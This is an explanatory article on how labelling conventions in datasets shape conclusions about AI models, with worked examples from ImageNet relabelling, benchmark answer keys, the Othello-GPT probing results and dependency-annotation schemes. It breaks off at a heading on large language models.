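# How labelling conventions in ground-truth datasets affect conclusions about AI models

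## What is a labelling convention, and how does it differ from a labelling error?

A ground-truth dataset is a collection of items, such as photographs, exam questions or sentences, each with a label that researchers treat as correct (the ground truth). In the simplest case, researchers judge an artificial intelligence (AI) model by showing it the items and reporting how often its answers match the labels. The standard example from computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on its 50,000 validation photographs is still the number that papers in the field report most often, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, who relabelled all of them for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026).

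A labelling convention is a choice about how to define labels or write them down that the facts about the items leave open. Whether to count a toy gun as a gun is such a choice, and so is where to put zero on a thermometer. Two careful people can differ on these without either making a mistake. A labelling error is a label that breaks the rule the dataset's makers had adopted. For example, ImageNet contained a photograph of a suspension bridge labelled "pier", although the photograph does not show a pier.

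The difference is easy to overlook, but it matters because a new convention can change what researchers conclude about a model that has not changed. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and their judges. They note that benchmark makers freeze the labels at release and that later benchmarks copy them, including the errors.

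### How researchers use the labels

To score a model on N items, researchers usually compute its accuracy:

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [pᵢ = yᵢ]

Here pᵢ is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the label, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The formula does not include the item itself, so once the model has answered, its score depends only on the labels and can change even if its answers stay the same. Researchers can also choose what counts as a match. Volkov and colleagues accept any of several labels when a photograph shows several objects, and they treat "laptop" and "notebook computer", which are separate but equivalent classes in ImageNet, as the same answer.

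Labels are also used to study what goes on inside a model. As a neural network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether the activations contain some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, researchers usually train a small model, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016).

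The researcher first fixes the property and collects items with labels for it, then runs the original model over the items and saves the activations h at one layer. The next step is to fit a formula, which for a linear probe is

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W is a table of weights and b a constant. Wh + b is thus a weighted sum of the activations plus an offset, and g turns it into a prediction, for example a probability for each class. Fitting means adjusting W and b until the predictions come as close as possible to the labels. Finally the researcher measures how well the probe does on items outside its training set. The original model stays as it was throughout.

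The result supports less than one might think. High accuracy means that the property can be read off the activations. It does not mean that the model makes any use of it, a point that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, stresses. Low accuracy means that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. With a linear probe, the labelling convention adds a further possibility: the information is there, but the labels put it in a form that no weighted sum can reproduce. (The best-known case is Othello-GPT, whose board became readable to a linear probe once researchers renamed the pieces.)

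Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the original model, the original model's training dataset and the dataset that supplies the probe's labels. Belinkov adds that researchers have to define the property they are probing for before they start, and that at the time they had hardly studied how the choice of probing dataset affects the result.

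### Errors, recodings, boundary choices and scale choices

The clearest labelling errors are labels that are wrong under any reading of the question. In one word problem from Land and Bikel's audit, Marin and a neighbour, Nancy, each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240, but the answer key gives 150 because the original solution in effect has Nancy eating one apple a day. The answer options don't include 240.

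A recoding is a change of labels that loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can turn the new labels back into the old ones. For example, actors facing the audience call the side on their left "stage left", while the audience calls it "house right". A list of props contains the same information in either set of terms. Some recodings also require context. A ship's officer who knows which way a passenger is facing can translate "on the passenger's left" into "port" and back exactly.

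A boundary choice decides which items fall into which category. The annotators who relabelled ImageNet repeatedly faced questions such as "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" and whether a face in a mirror is a face. If they move the toy guns from the guns to the toys, the classes change, and someone who sees only the new labels can't tell the former guns from the other toys. Volkov and colleagues avoided this problem by adding tags for artificial depictions and for reflections, so that a later user can use either boundary.

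A scale choice sets the zero, the unit size, the number of points and the endpoint wording of a scale for numerical labels. Celsius, unlike Fahrenheit, has its zero at the freezing point of water. Choosing between these two scales is also a recoding, since a formula converts one to the other. Other scale choices are not recodings because the original labels can't be recovered. If a hotel website replaces its ten-point ratings with five stars, for example, a hotel with four stars could previously have had a 7 or an 8.

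Actual items can be harder to sort. In another problem from the audit, James hires a horse-drawn carriage from 5 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free. The first paid hour costs $15, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". If that means twice the first hour's price, James pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75, the answer in the key. If the price doubles every hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105, the answer 107 of 134 models gave. Land and Bikel find the doubling more natural but class the item as subjective. The key in effect reflects a choice between two readings of the wording, so this case is closer to the toy gun than to the apples.

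Land and Bikel's statistical method flags an item when stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to give the answer in the key. It flagged both the carriage item and the apples item, so the models' answers could not have revealed the difference between them. Only human review could show that one key is wrong and the other is one of two defensible readings.

### How many labels are wrong?

Even a count of errors depends on conventions. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares their annotations with an earlier relabelling called ReaL. Volkov's annotators drew a box around each noticeable object, and Guo counts an original label as wrong if none of the boxes has its class. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. The share of original labels counted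 as wrong is 11.1% with the newer annotations and 15.7% with ReaL.

The two relabellings disagree more than the modest gap between their error rates suggests. They agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs. Since they disagree on the other 14%, the share counted as errors in both is about (11.1 + 15.7 − 14) / 2, or a little over 6%. About two fifths of the errors on the newer list are therefore missing from ReaL's, and nearly three fifths of the errors on ReaL's list are missing from the newer one.

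Some of this must come from mistakes in one relabelling or the other, and some probably comes from the labelling rules. Volkov and colleagues find objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the photographs, compared with 14.9% in ReaL, and they attribute the high figure to their original instruction to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team later narrowed the instruction to objects that stand out on first viewing.

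That revision had a reason behind it, as boundary choices usually do. Most recodings can fairly be called arbitrary. For example, left and right on a stage can be named from the actors' side or the audience's, and the props stay where they are. The choice of label for a toy gun is better called contestable, which is a weaker criticism. A toy shop owner has good grounds to file it under toys, while a researcher who studies whether models recognise shapes has good grounds to file it under guns, and each could understand the other's argument.

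Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers too readily treat disagreement among annotators as noise, when some of it arises because questions are subjective or have several plausible answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) accepts this but stresses that annotators also make errors. In its dataset, annotators label whether one sentence follows from another and explain each label. The explanations should help distinguish errors from valid disagreement, because an annotator can give a sensible reason for a label based on a different reading of the sentence, but not for one chosen by clicking the wrong button.

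Philosophers have had a similar argument about physical quantities. Ernst Mach observed that the liquids in thermometers expand at different rates when heated, and concluded that there is no fact about which of them expands evenly until someone picks a standard liquid. Realists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports, that measurement error would then make no sense, because there would be no true value to miss. Each view fits some labels. The key with 150 apples misses a true value, but it is much less clear that the toy gun has one.

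### Scale types and meaningful statements

Since the 1940s, psychology has had a test for conventions that involve numbers. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) argued that the members' disagreement was really about the meaning of "measurement". Stevens defined it as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and distinguished four types of scale by how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

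| Scale | Permitted change | Example | A claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football shirts | A and B are in the same class |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | A is harder than B |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero | Temperature in Celsius | The gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above zero | Length | A is twice as long as B |

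The permitted changes get fewer from top to bottom, so a claim that survives on one line also survives on every line below it.

Measurement theorists therefore require that a meaningful numerical statement, if true, stay true under every permitted change of scale. The encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that scientists have little use for statements that are true on one scale and false on another.

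The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts zero. If the afternoon is 20°C and the night is 10°C, the ratio is 2 in Celsius. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F, and the ratio is 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, it is about 1.04.

The added constant b changes ratios, since (ax₁ + b) / (ax₂ + b) equals x₁ / x₂ only if b is zero or the two temperatures are equal. Subtracting one temperature from another cancels b and leaves a(x₁ − x₂), so it is meaningful to say that the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 0°C to 10°C. In Fahrenheit, these are the rises from 50 to 68 and from 32 to 50, both 18 degrees.

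AI research routinely uses such scales. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the type of a model's architecture as an example of a nominal label. Ratings of agreement from 1 to 7 have an order, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no obvious reason why the step from 5 to 6 should equal the step from 6 to 7.

The abilities that Land and Bikel estimated for 114 models are at best on an interval scale. In their formula, a model's chance of giving the answer in the key depends on s × (θ − d), where θ is the model's ability, d is the item's difficulty and s is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Adding 5 to every θ and d leaves that chance unchanged, as does doubling every θ and d and halving every s. To get definite numbers, Land and Bikel had to pull the average ability to zero and the spread to one. A claim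 that one model is "twice as able" as another on this scale would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of zero.

Stevens went further and argued that the scale type determines which statistics are proper, so strictly nobody should average ordinal ratings. He conceded that people who break this rule often get fruitful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using the four types as a guide in statistical software, which they say ignores the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection counts against a ban on averages, but much less against the narrower idea of listing the changes that leave the facts the same and checking whether a claim still holds under them.

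That idea covers recodings, including changes of zero and unit, and some measures are defined so that no recoding changes them. It does not fully apply to choices about where a category's boundary lies. Fahrenheit and Celsius readings contain the same information, so something is wrong with a claim that holds in only one of them. But a claim that holds only when toy guns count as guns may be sound, though readers need to know that it uses "guns" in that sense.

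### A test for dependence on a convention

Researchers can still test the effect of any of these conventions in the same way, by changing the convention, keeping the model and the items fixed, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. They can recalculate an accuracy score from the model's stored answers, or retrain a probe on its saved activations, without running the model again.

One of Guo's findings holds under both the newer annotations and ReaL. Photographs that all 66 classifiers in one family get wrong are far more likely than photographs in general to have a wrong label. By the newer annotations, 61% of these photographs have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. By ReaL, the figures are 69% and 15.7%.

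Changing the labels can change which model ranks higher. On ImageNet's original labels, the classifier EffNetV2 beats SigLIP2-g, a model that learned from images together with text, by 87.1% to 86.7%. On Volkov and colleagues' labels for the same photographs, SigLIP2-g wins by 89.0% to 88.2%. The new labels correct errors and also accept more than one answer for many photographs, so the reversal shows that the ranking depends on the labels, but not whether it depends on a convention. Testing that would require correcting the errors first, then changing only the rule for photographs with several objects.

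## How did renaming the pieces make Othello-GPT's board readable by a linear probe?

The Othello-GPT case isolates the effect of a labelling convention much better than the ImageNet relabelling does, because every label was correct under both conventions and the model's activations stayed the same. Researchers still had to change a conclusion about how the model represents the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. They wanted to know whether it would learn only correlations between moves or also represent the position on the board.

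### The game and the model

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and all the trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. So the list of moves directly shows who first played on a square, but not who holds it now.

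Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each playable square. The input did not include piece colours, whose turn it was or the layout of the board. The model had eight layers, each with 512 activations per move, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal play to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

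### Two sets of labels

Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty after each move and trained linear probes to predict these labels from Othello-GPT's activations. The probes' error rate never fell below 20%. That was only a little better than the same kind of probe did on an untrained network with random weights, where the best error rate was 26.7%.

Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, which computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero (an operation called ReLU), and takes weighted sums of the results. The error rate fell to 1.7% on the trained model but stayed above 25% on the untrained one, so the trained model's activations clearly contained the board position. The researchers inferred that the model's representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form", and in their conclusion called it "nonlinear in an essential way".

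Because only a nonlinear probe seemed able to read Othello-GPT's board, the model looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a network represents each property as a direction in its activation space, so that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. Many attempts to work out how networks compute rely on this hypothesis, so the inference mattered beyond board games.

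Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but changed the labels. They labelled an occupied square "mine" if its disc belonged to the player about to move, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is, even though the disc has not changed. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 75.0% when the labels were black, white and empty.

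Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and compared the two sets of labels layer by layer. The first two columns of percentages below show their results. The last column shows the accuracy of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe on the original model.

| Layer | Linear probe, black/white/empty | Linear probe, mine/yours/empty | Nonlinear probe, black/white/empty |
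|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |

With the ownership labels, the linear probe is more accurate at every layer than the nonlinear probe was with the colour labels, though the two results come from separately trained models. The linear probe's accuracy with ownership labels also rises through the first six layers, whereas a researcher who used it with only the colour labels would think that the layers after the first add nothing to the representation of the board.

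Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built a predictor that uses who played on each square but does not compute the flips. It scored about 80% with either set of labels, so the new labels do not simply make the question easier.

### Why a weighted sum cannot recover the colours

Take one occupied square. Let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then

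colour = m × p

| Disc belongs to | To move | m | p | m × p | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose that a weighted sum of m and p could separate the colours. There would then be weights a and b and a constant k such that am + bp + k is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require

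a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0

Adding these gives 2k > 0. The two white rows require

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0

Adding these gives 2k < 0, which is a contradiction, so no such weights exist. (A three-way probe computes a separate sum for each class, but the difference between its black sum and its white sum is itself a weighted sum, so the argument still applies.)

A disc's colour is uncorrelated with its ownership, meaning whether it belongs to the player to move. If black and "mine" are coded as +1 and white and "yours" as −1, the product of the two labels is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so it averages zero over games in which each player has the move half the time. A black disc shifts the activations in one direction on Black's turns and in the opposite direction on White's, and a linear probe has to use the same weights for both.

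If the probe is given only positions with Black to move, p is always +1 and black pieces always belong to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe should then succeed with the old colour labels too.

A nonlinear probe can compute the product itself:

m × p = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1

If m and p are both +1, for example, the right-hand side is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. If they differ, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Two ReLU units per square are enough to compute the product, so the nonlinear probe's success did not show that the model's representation was nonlinear. The probe may have extracted ownership and the turn, both represented linearly, and multiplied them.

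The best any weighted sum can do on the table of four cases is to get three right. For example, m + p − 1 is positive only in the first row, so it misclassifies only the last. It is tempting to see this as the source of the 75% in the experiments, but the match is a coincidence. The real labels include empty squares, which make up about 46% of the total in Garg's test positions, and Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the moves can tell whether a square is occupied. A probe that recognises every empty square and tosses a coin for the rest would score

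46% + (54% / 2) = 73%

Garg's linear probe scored 74.5% with the colour labels. If it classified every empty square correctly, it was right about only 53% of the discs, which is barely better than a coin flip and far below the 75% in the toy table.

A network could compute the product m × p in its layers and give the result its own direction. A linear probe would then find the colours as well, so the low score is evidence that Othello-GPT does not do this accurately.

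### Does the model use these directions?

Since a probe can read information that the model never uses, both teams also altered the activations to see whether the predictions changed. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions, picked one square in each, and adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe classified that square differently. They then let the model finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 positions that legal play could never produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

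Nanda and colleagues replaced the step-by-step adjustment with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αd

Here x stands for the activations, d for the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square, and α for the size of the push. Changing the owner of a disc in this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the older method's 0.12. Erasing a disc by pushing towards "empty" reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

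Interventions based on either set of labels change the model's moves, so the relabelling did not undermine the 2022 claim that the model uses its representation of the board. It also follows that successful steering alone could not have shown which labels fit better. With the ownership labels, one vector works throughout the game, although turning a disc black requires pushing towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "yours" on White's.

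Hazineh and colleagues intervened at one layer at a time and found that this worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Intervening in the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although a linear probe could read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. A linear probe could also read the board in models with only one layer, which did not use it. Good labels can therefore make a property easy to read even where the model does not depend on it.

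Late in the game, the model may have another way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that it often computes the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes the board, possibly because few empty squares remain and most of them are legal. Changing the board representation after move 30 still worked, however, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

### A convention or the natural variable?

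The change of labels is a recoding, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white" and back without loss. Counting the moves usually shows whose turn it is. But a player with no legal move has to pass, and the input does not mark passes, as Garg notes, so the only way to be certain is to replay the game from the move list.

Nonlinear probes had already recovered the board state in 2022, so only the claim about its form changed. The original measurement still holds, since linear probes do badly on black and white labels in all the later experiments. The mistake was inferring that the board state has no simple linear form because the colours have none. Nanda and colleagues therefore say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones.

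Most ways of renaming the pieces would not have changed how well a linear probe could read the board. Many of the one-to-one substitutions that Stevens allows on a nominal scale leave a probe's accuracy the same. If a researcher swaps "mine" and "yours" throughout the dataset, for example, the probe can swap the corresponding weights and score the same. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a smaller board, codes "theirs" as +1 and "mine" as −1, but the opposite coding would work equally well.

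The renaming that made the board readable depends on whose turn it is. In the code for that replication, a single line reverses the sign of the board at every second move. The new labels are a one-to-one substitution for the old ones within any one position, but not across the whole dataset, because "black" becomes "mine" in half the positions and "yours" in the other half. A linear probe uses the same weights for every position, so it cannot compensate for a substitution that changes with the turn.

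Ownership is arguably the natural variable for this model. Hazineh and colleagues argue that the rule for legal moves requires knowing only which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. If all the discs on a board change colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. A network that represents ownership instead of colour therefore doesn't need separate versions of the rule for Black and White.

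Some of the evidence for this comes from attention heads rather than from probes. Attention heads are the components of a transformer, the type of network used here, that select which earlier moves to draw information from. Nanda and colleagues found some heads that always select the moves of the player about to play and others that always select the opponent's, which means that they switch between odd and even moves at every step. A head that tracked the black discs would select the same player's moves throughout the game. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 are of the two kinds that Nanda and colleagues found.

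Evidence from individual neurons is weaker on this point. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons they examined in layer 5 fairly well with short decision rules, such as "this square is empty, the next is theirs and the one after is mine". But the rules described the board only by ownership, so the result shows that ownership works well without showing that colour would work worse.

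Nanda and colleagues are cautious about calling any variable natural, and they warn of "projecting our preconceptions". Their example is Newton's law of gravity, which divides by the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron in some model tracked that square, one researcher could call it a nonlinear representation of distance, and another could call it a linear representation of squared distance. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

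For predicting legal moves, it is more natural to label discs as the player's own or the opponent's than as black or white, because the rules are the same for both colours. Representing colour would be more useful to a model trained to predict whether Black or White wins, since the winner is the colour with more discs at the end. With enough freedom to invent labels, researchers could make some labelling fit almost any activations, but here the new labels follow from the rules of the game, and evidence from interventions and attention heads independently supports them.

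Ownership labels have since become a standard starting point for work on Othello-GPT. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls them "egocentric" and uses "current", "opponent" and "empty". *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used "own", "enemy" and "empty", and reported that the accuracy of linear probes rises from layer to layer. Judging by Hazineh and colleagues' figures, Du, Hong and colleagues would have found almost no change between layers with colour labels.

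## Does the annotation scheme decide which grammar a model seems to know?

The rules of Othello give researchers a reason to prefer ownership labels to colour labels. Linguists have no equivalent rules for annotating sentences, and they disagree about matters as basic as whether "can" or "eat" is the main word in "can eat". A study of whether a language model has learned grammar usually compares the model with sentences annotated under one scheme, so its result may depend on which scheme the annotators used.

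### Two trees for one sentence

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence except the root to another word, its head. Universal Dependencies (UD), a project that covers 186 languages, treats content words, such as nouns and main verbs, as heads. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), an alternative from 2018, treats many function words as heads, including auxiliary verbs and prepositions. In "she has slept", the root is therefore "slept" in UD and "has" in SUD.

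| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| she | slept | has |
| has | slept | none (root) |
| slept | none (root) | has |

Researchers usually score a predicted tree by the share of words given the right head. A perfect UD tree for this sentence scores 0 out of 3 against the SUD labels. Ignoring the direction of the links helps only partly. UD links "she" and "has" to "slept", while SUD links "she" and "slept" to "has", so only one of the two links matches, the one between "has" and "slept".

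UD is designed to make trees similar across languages, so the verb for sleeping is the root in both English "she will sleep" and French "elle dormira", where a verb ending marks the future. SUD is designed to show how languages differ on the surface, so the English root is "will". Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, chose SUD for their annotated sentences in nine African languages, partly because many Bantu languages mark tense with separate words. They note that fixed rules can convert SUD trees to UD and back. Switching between the schemes is therefore a recoding, although the rules require information about which words are auxiliaries, prepositions and so on.

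### The structural probe

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested whether UD or SUD better fits the activations of two language models, BERT and ELMo. They used treebanks (collections of annotated sentences) in 13 languages, each in a UD and a SUD version. They tested a single BERT model trained on 104 languages and a separate ELMo model for each of the 13.

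Their tool was the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning had introduced in 2019. It does not predict a label for each word. It predicts how many links separate two words in the tree, and how many links separate a word from the root:

distance between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

depth of word i ≈ ‖Chᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ stands for the model's activations at word i, and B and C are tables of weights that researchers fit to the annotated trees. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries. To turn the predictions into a tree, Kulmizev and colleagues took the shallowest word as the root, allowed links only from shallower to deeper words, and chose the tree with the smallest total distance.

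UD did better than SUD on average. In BERT, its lead was 3 percentage points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe could use a weighted average of all the layers. In Italian and Japanese, the lead was 10 points or more in the middle layers. SUD did somewhat better in Basque, and neither scheme was clearly better in Finnish or Korean. Kulmizev and colleagues also put Turkish in this last group, but elsewhere they give its scores as 52 for UD and 43 for SUD. When they cut every treebank to the size of the smallest, 3,664 sentences, the gap between the schemes hardly changed.

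### Why taller trees score worse

SUD trees are taller than UD trees because function words come between content words. In "she has slept in the house", the longest path down from the root in UD is slept → house → the, which has two links. In SUD it is has → slept → in → house → the, which has four. Across the 13 treebanks, the average height is 4.20 in UD and 5.91 in SUD.

The difference in tree height varies greatly by language. UD's lead in the probe's results tended to be larger for languages whose trees gained more height from the switch to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82.

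| Language | Prepositions and postpositions | Height in UD | Height in SUD | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25% of words | 4.40 | 8.18 | UD |
| Hindi | 22% | 4.25 | 7.41 | UD |
| Italian | 14% | 4.21 | 6.28 | UD |
| Chinese | 5% | 4.30 | 6.56 | UD |
| Finnish | 2% | 3.42 | 4.22 | Neither |
| Korean | 2% | 3.86 | 4.07 | Neither |
| Basque | 2% | 3.49 | 4.18 | SUD |

Structural probes are less accurate on deep trees even when the scheme stays the same. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained them on UD trees and the activations of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The probes found fewer of the correct links as the head's depth increased, and at a depth of ten they did about as well as an untrained method that used the raw activations. A scheme with taller trees would therefore be at a disadvantage whatever the model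 had learned. The probes also missed more links between words that were far apart. This should have helped SUD, whose links are slightly shorter (3.00 words on average, compared with 3.14 in UD), but Kulmizev and colleagues found no significant relation between differences in link length and differences in score.

They also tested whether SUD trees are simply harder to predict from text. They trained full parsers, programs that produce a tree for a sentence, by adjusting BERT itself on each scheme. The parsers gave 89.9% of words the right head in UD and 89.6% in SUD, which was not a statistically significant difference. So SUD is about as easy to learn as UD when training can adjust BERT. It may still be harder for a structural probe, which uses fixed activations and only two tables of weights.

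UD's lead does not seem to come only from moving the same difficulty to other words. In "chased the cat from the room", the phrase "from the room" could modify either "chased" or "cat". Choosing between them determines the head of "from" under SUD and the head of "room" under UD, where "from" attaches to "room". If the difficulty only moved, SUD would lose accuracy on prepositions and gain it on nouns. Kulmizev and colleagues found lower accuracy on prepositions but no matching gain on nouns.

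### What can "the model prefers UD" mean?

Neither BERT nor ELMo was originally trained on dependency trees, so "preference" can only describe how well their activations fit the labels. A simplified case shows how the fit could differ between annotation schemes even though the labels contain the same information.

Suppose a model's activations match UD perfectly. The subject's activations minus the verb's always equal the same vector s, and an auxiliary's minus the verb's always equal the same vector a. The two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. In "she has slept", the squared distance to "slept" is then 1 from both "she" and "has", and the squared distance between "she" and "has" is 2, matching the distances in the UD tree.

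A probe trained on SUD needs different distances. In "she has slept", the subject and the main verb are now two links apart, which requires

‖Bs‖² = 2

In "she slept", which has no auxiliary, they are still one link apart, which requires

‖Bs‖² = 1

No table of weights B satisfies both. Likewise, if a model matched SUD in the same way, no UD probe could get every distance right. As with the colours in Othello, the translation between the labels depends on context, in this case on whether there is an auxiliary.

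A lead for UD could thus be evidence of how a model represents grammar. But in the actual treebanks, switching to SUD changes both the heads and the height of the trees, so the lead could also come from the probe's weakness with tall trees. The results support only the narrower claim that, in most of the 13 languages, a structural probe recovers UD trees from these activations more accurately than SUD trees. It would be wrong to conclude that the models know the grammar in UD but not in SUD, since anyone with a correct UD tree and the parts of speech can work out most of the SUD tree.

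Kulmizev and colleagues did not alter the activations, so their study also does not show that the models use UD-like structure when they predict words. Agarwal and colleagues gave some reason to doubt that they do in 2025, when they compared 32 models and found that structural-probe accuracy did not predict how well a model told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

### Scores that ignore disputed heads

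Researchers who built parsers had run into this problem a decade earlier. An unsupervised parser learns to produce syntax trees without seeing annotated ones, so it gets no information about which word annotators would choose as the head of "can eat". In *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011) took three leading unsupervised parsers and changed at most 18 of their several thousand parameters, mainly to reverse links whose direction linguists dispute. The scores rose by 9.3 to 15.1 percentage points. About 43% of the words in their newspaper texts belonged to at least one disputed structure, and researchers were using three different sets of "correct" trees for the same texts.

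An existing score, undirected accuracy, was meant to solve this. It accepts a word's predicted head if the correct tree links the two words in either direction. Schwartz and colleagues showed that it still penalises a reversed link. In "I want to eat", for example, the labels make "eat" depend on "want" and "to" depend on "eat". If a parser reverses the link between "to" and "eat", "to" then depends on "want", and undirected accuracy marks "to" wrong because the correct tree doesn't link those two words. Their own score, Neutral Edge Direction (NED), also accepts the head of the correct head. Since "want" is the head of "eat", NED counts "to" as correct.

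A perfect UD tree of "she has slept", scored against SUD, gets 1 out of 3 on undirected accuracy and 2 out of 3 on NED. NED still counts "she" as wrong, because reversing the link between "has" and "slept" also changes which word the subject attaches to. NED can be too lenient as well. Linguists agree that "house" is the head of "big house", but NED accepts "big" as the head too, so Schwartz and colleagues recommend reporting NED next to the ordinary score.

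With NED, the effect of the parameter changes shrank to between −3.6 and +4.2 points. The parser still scored higher on structures that its statistical model could learn more easily from annotated examples. A neutral score therefore removes the penalty for choosing the other head, but a scheme that suits the tool keeps its advantage. Structural probes have the same problem with tall trees.

In *Evaluating Dependency Parsing*, Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson objected that NED covers only small structures and ignores the type of each link. Their method, TedEval, converts each dependency tree into nested groups of words, without arrows between them. It then builds a common tree that keeps only the groupings on which the schemes agree, and counts the edits needed to turn the parser's tree into this common tree. It does not penalise edits that the correct tree in the parser's own scheme would also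 need. Both trees for "she has slept" become a single group of three words, so a parser that produces either one gets full marks if the score ignores link types.

Tsarfaty and colleagues trained the same parser once on data with content words as heads and once on data with function words as heads. Each version gave 88% to 90% of words the right head under its own scheme, but only about 61% under the other. On the common trees, both scored about 95%, with no significant difference. With another parser, a gap of 0.2 points remained. The common trees leave out anything on which the schemes conflict, so the score does not test it. For example, if one scheme groups "have worked" within "would have worked" and another groups "would have", the common tree has neither group.

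Some findings hold under both schemes without a special score. *The Grammar Does the Work* (Gerdes, 2026) compares the distance between linked words in 122 languages. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 conceived and wrote the study, with prompts and editorial oversight from Gerdes. In UD, links that mark grammatical function, such as those of articles and auxiliaries, span 1.71 words on average, while links like those between verbs and their subjects span 2.87. In SUD, the averages are 1.65 and 2.48. The averages depend on the scheme, but the functional links are shorter in every language under both.

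### Large language models

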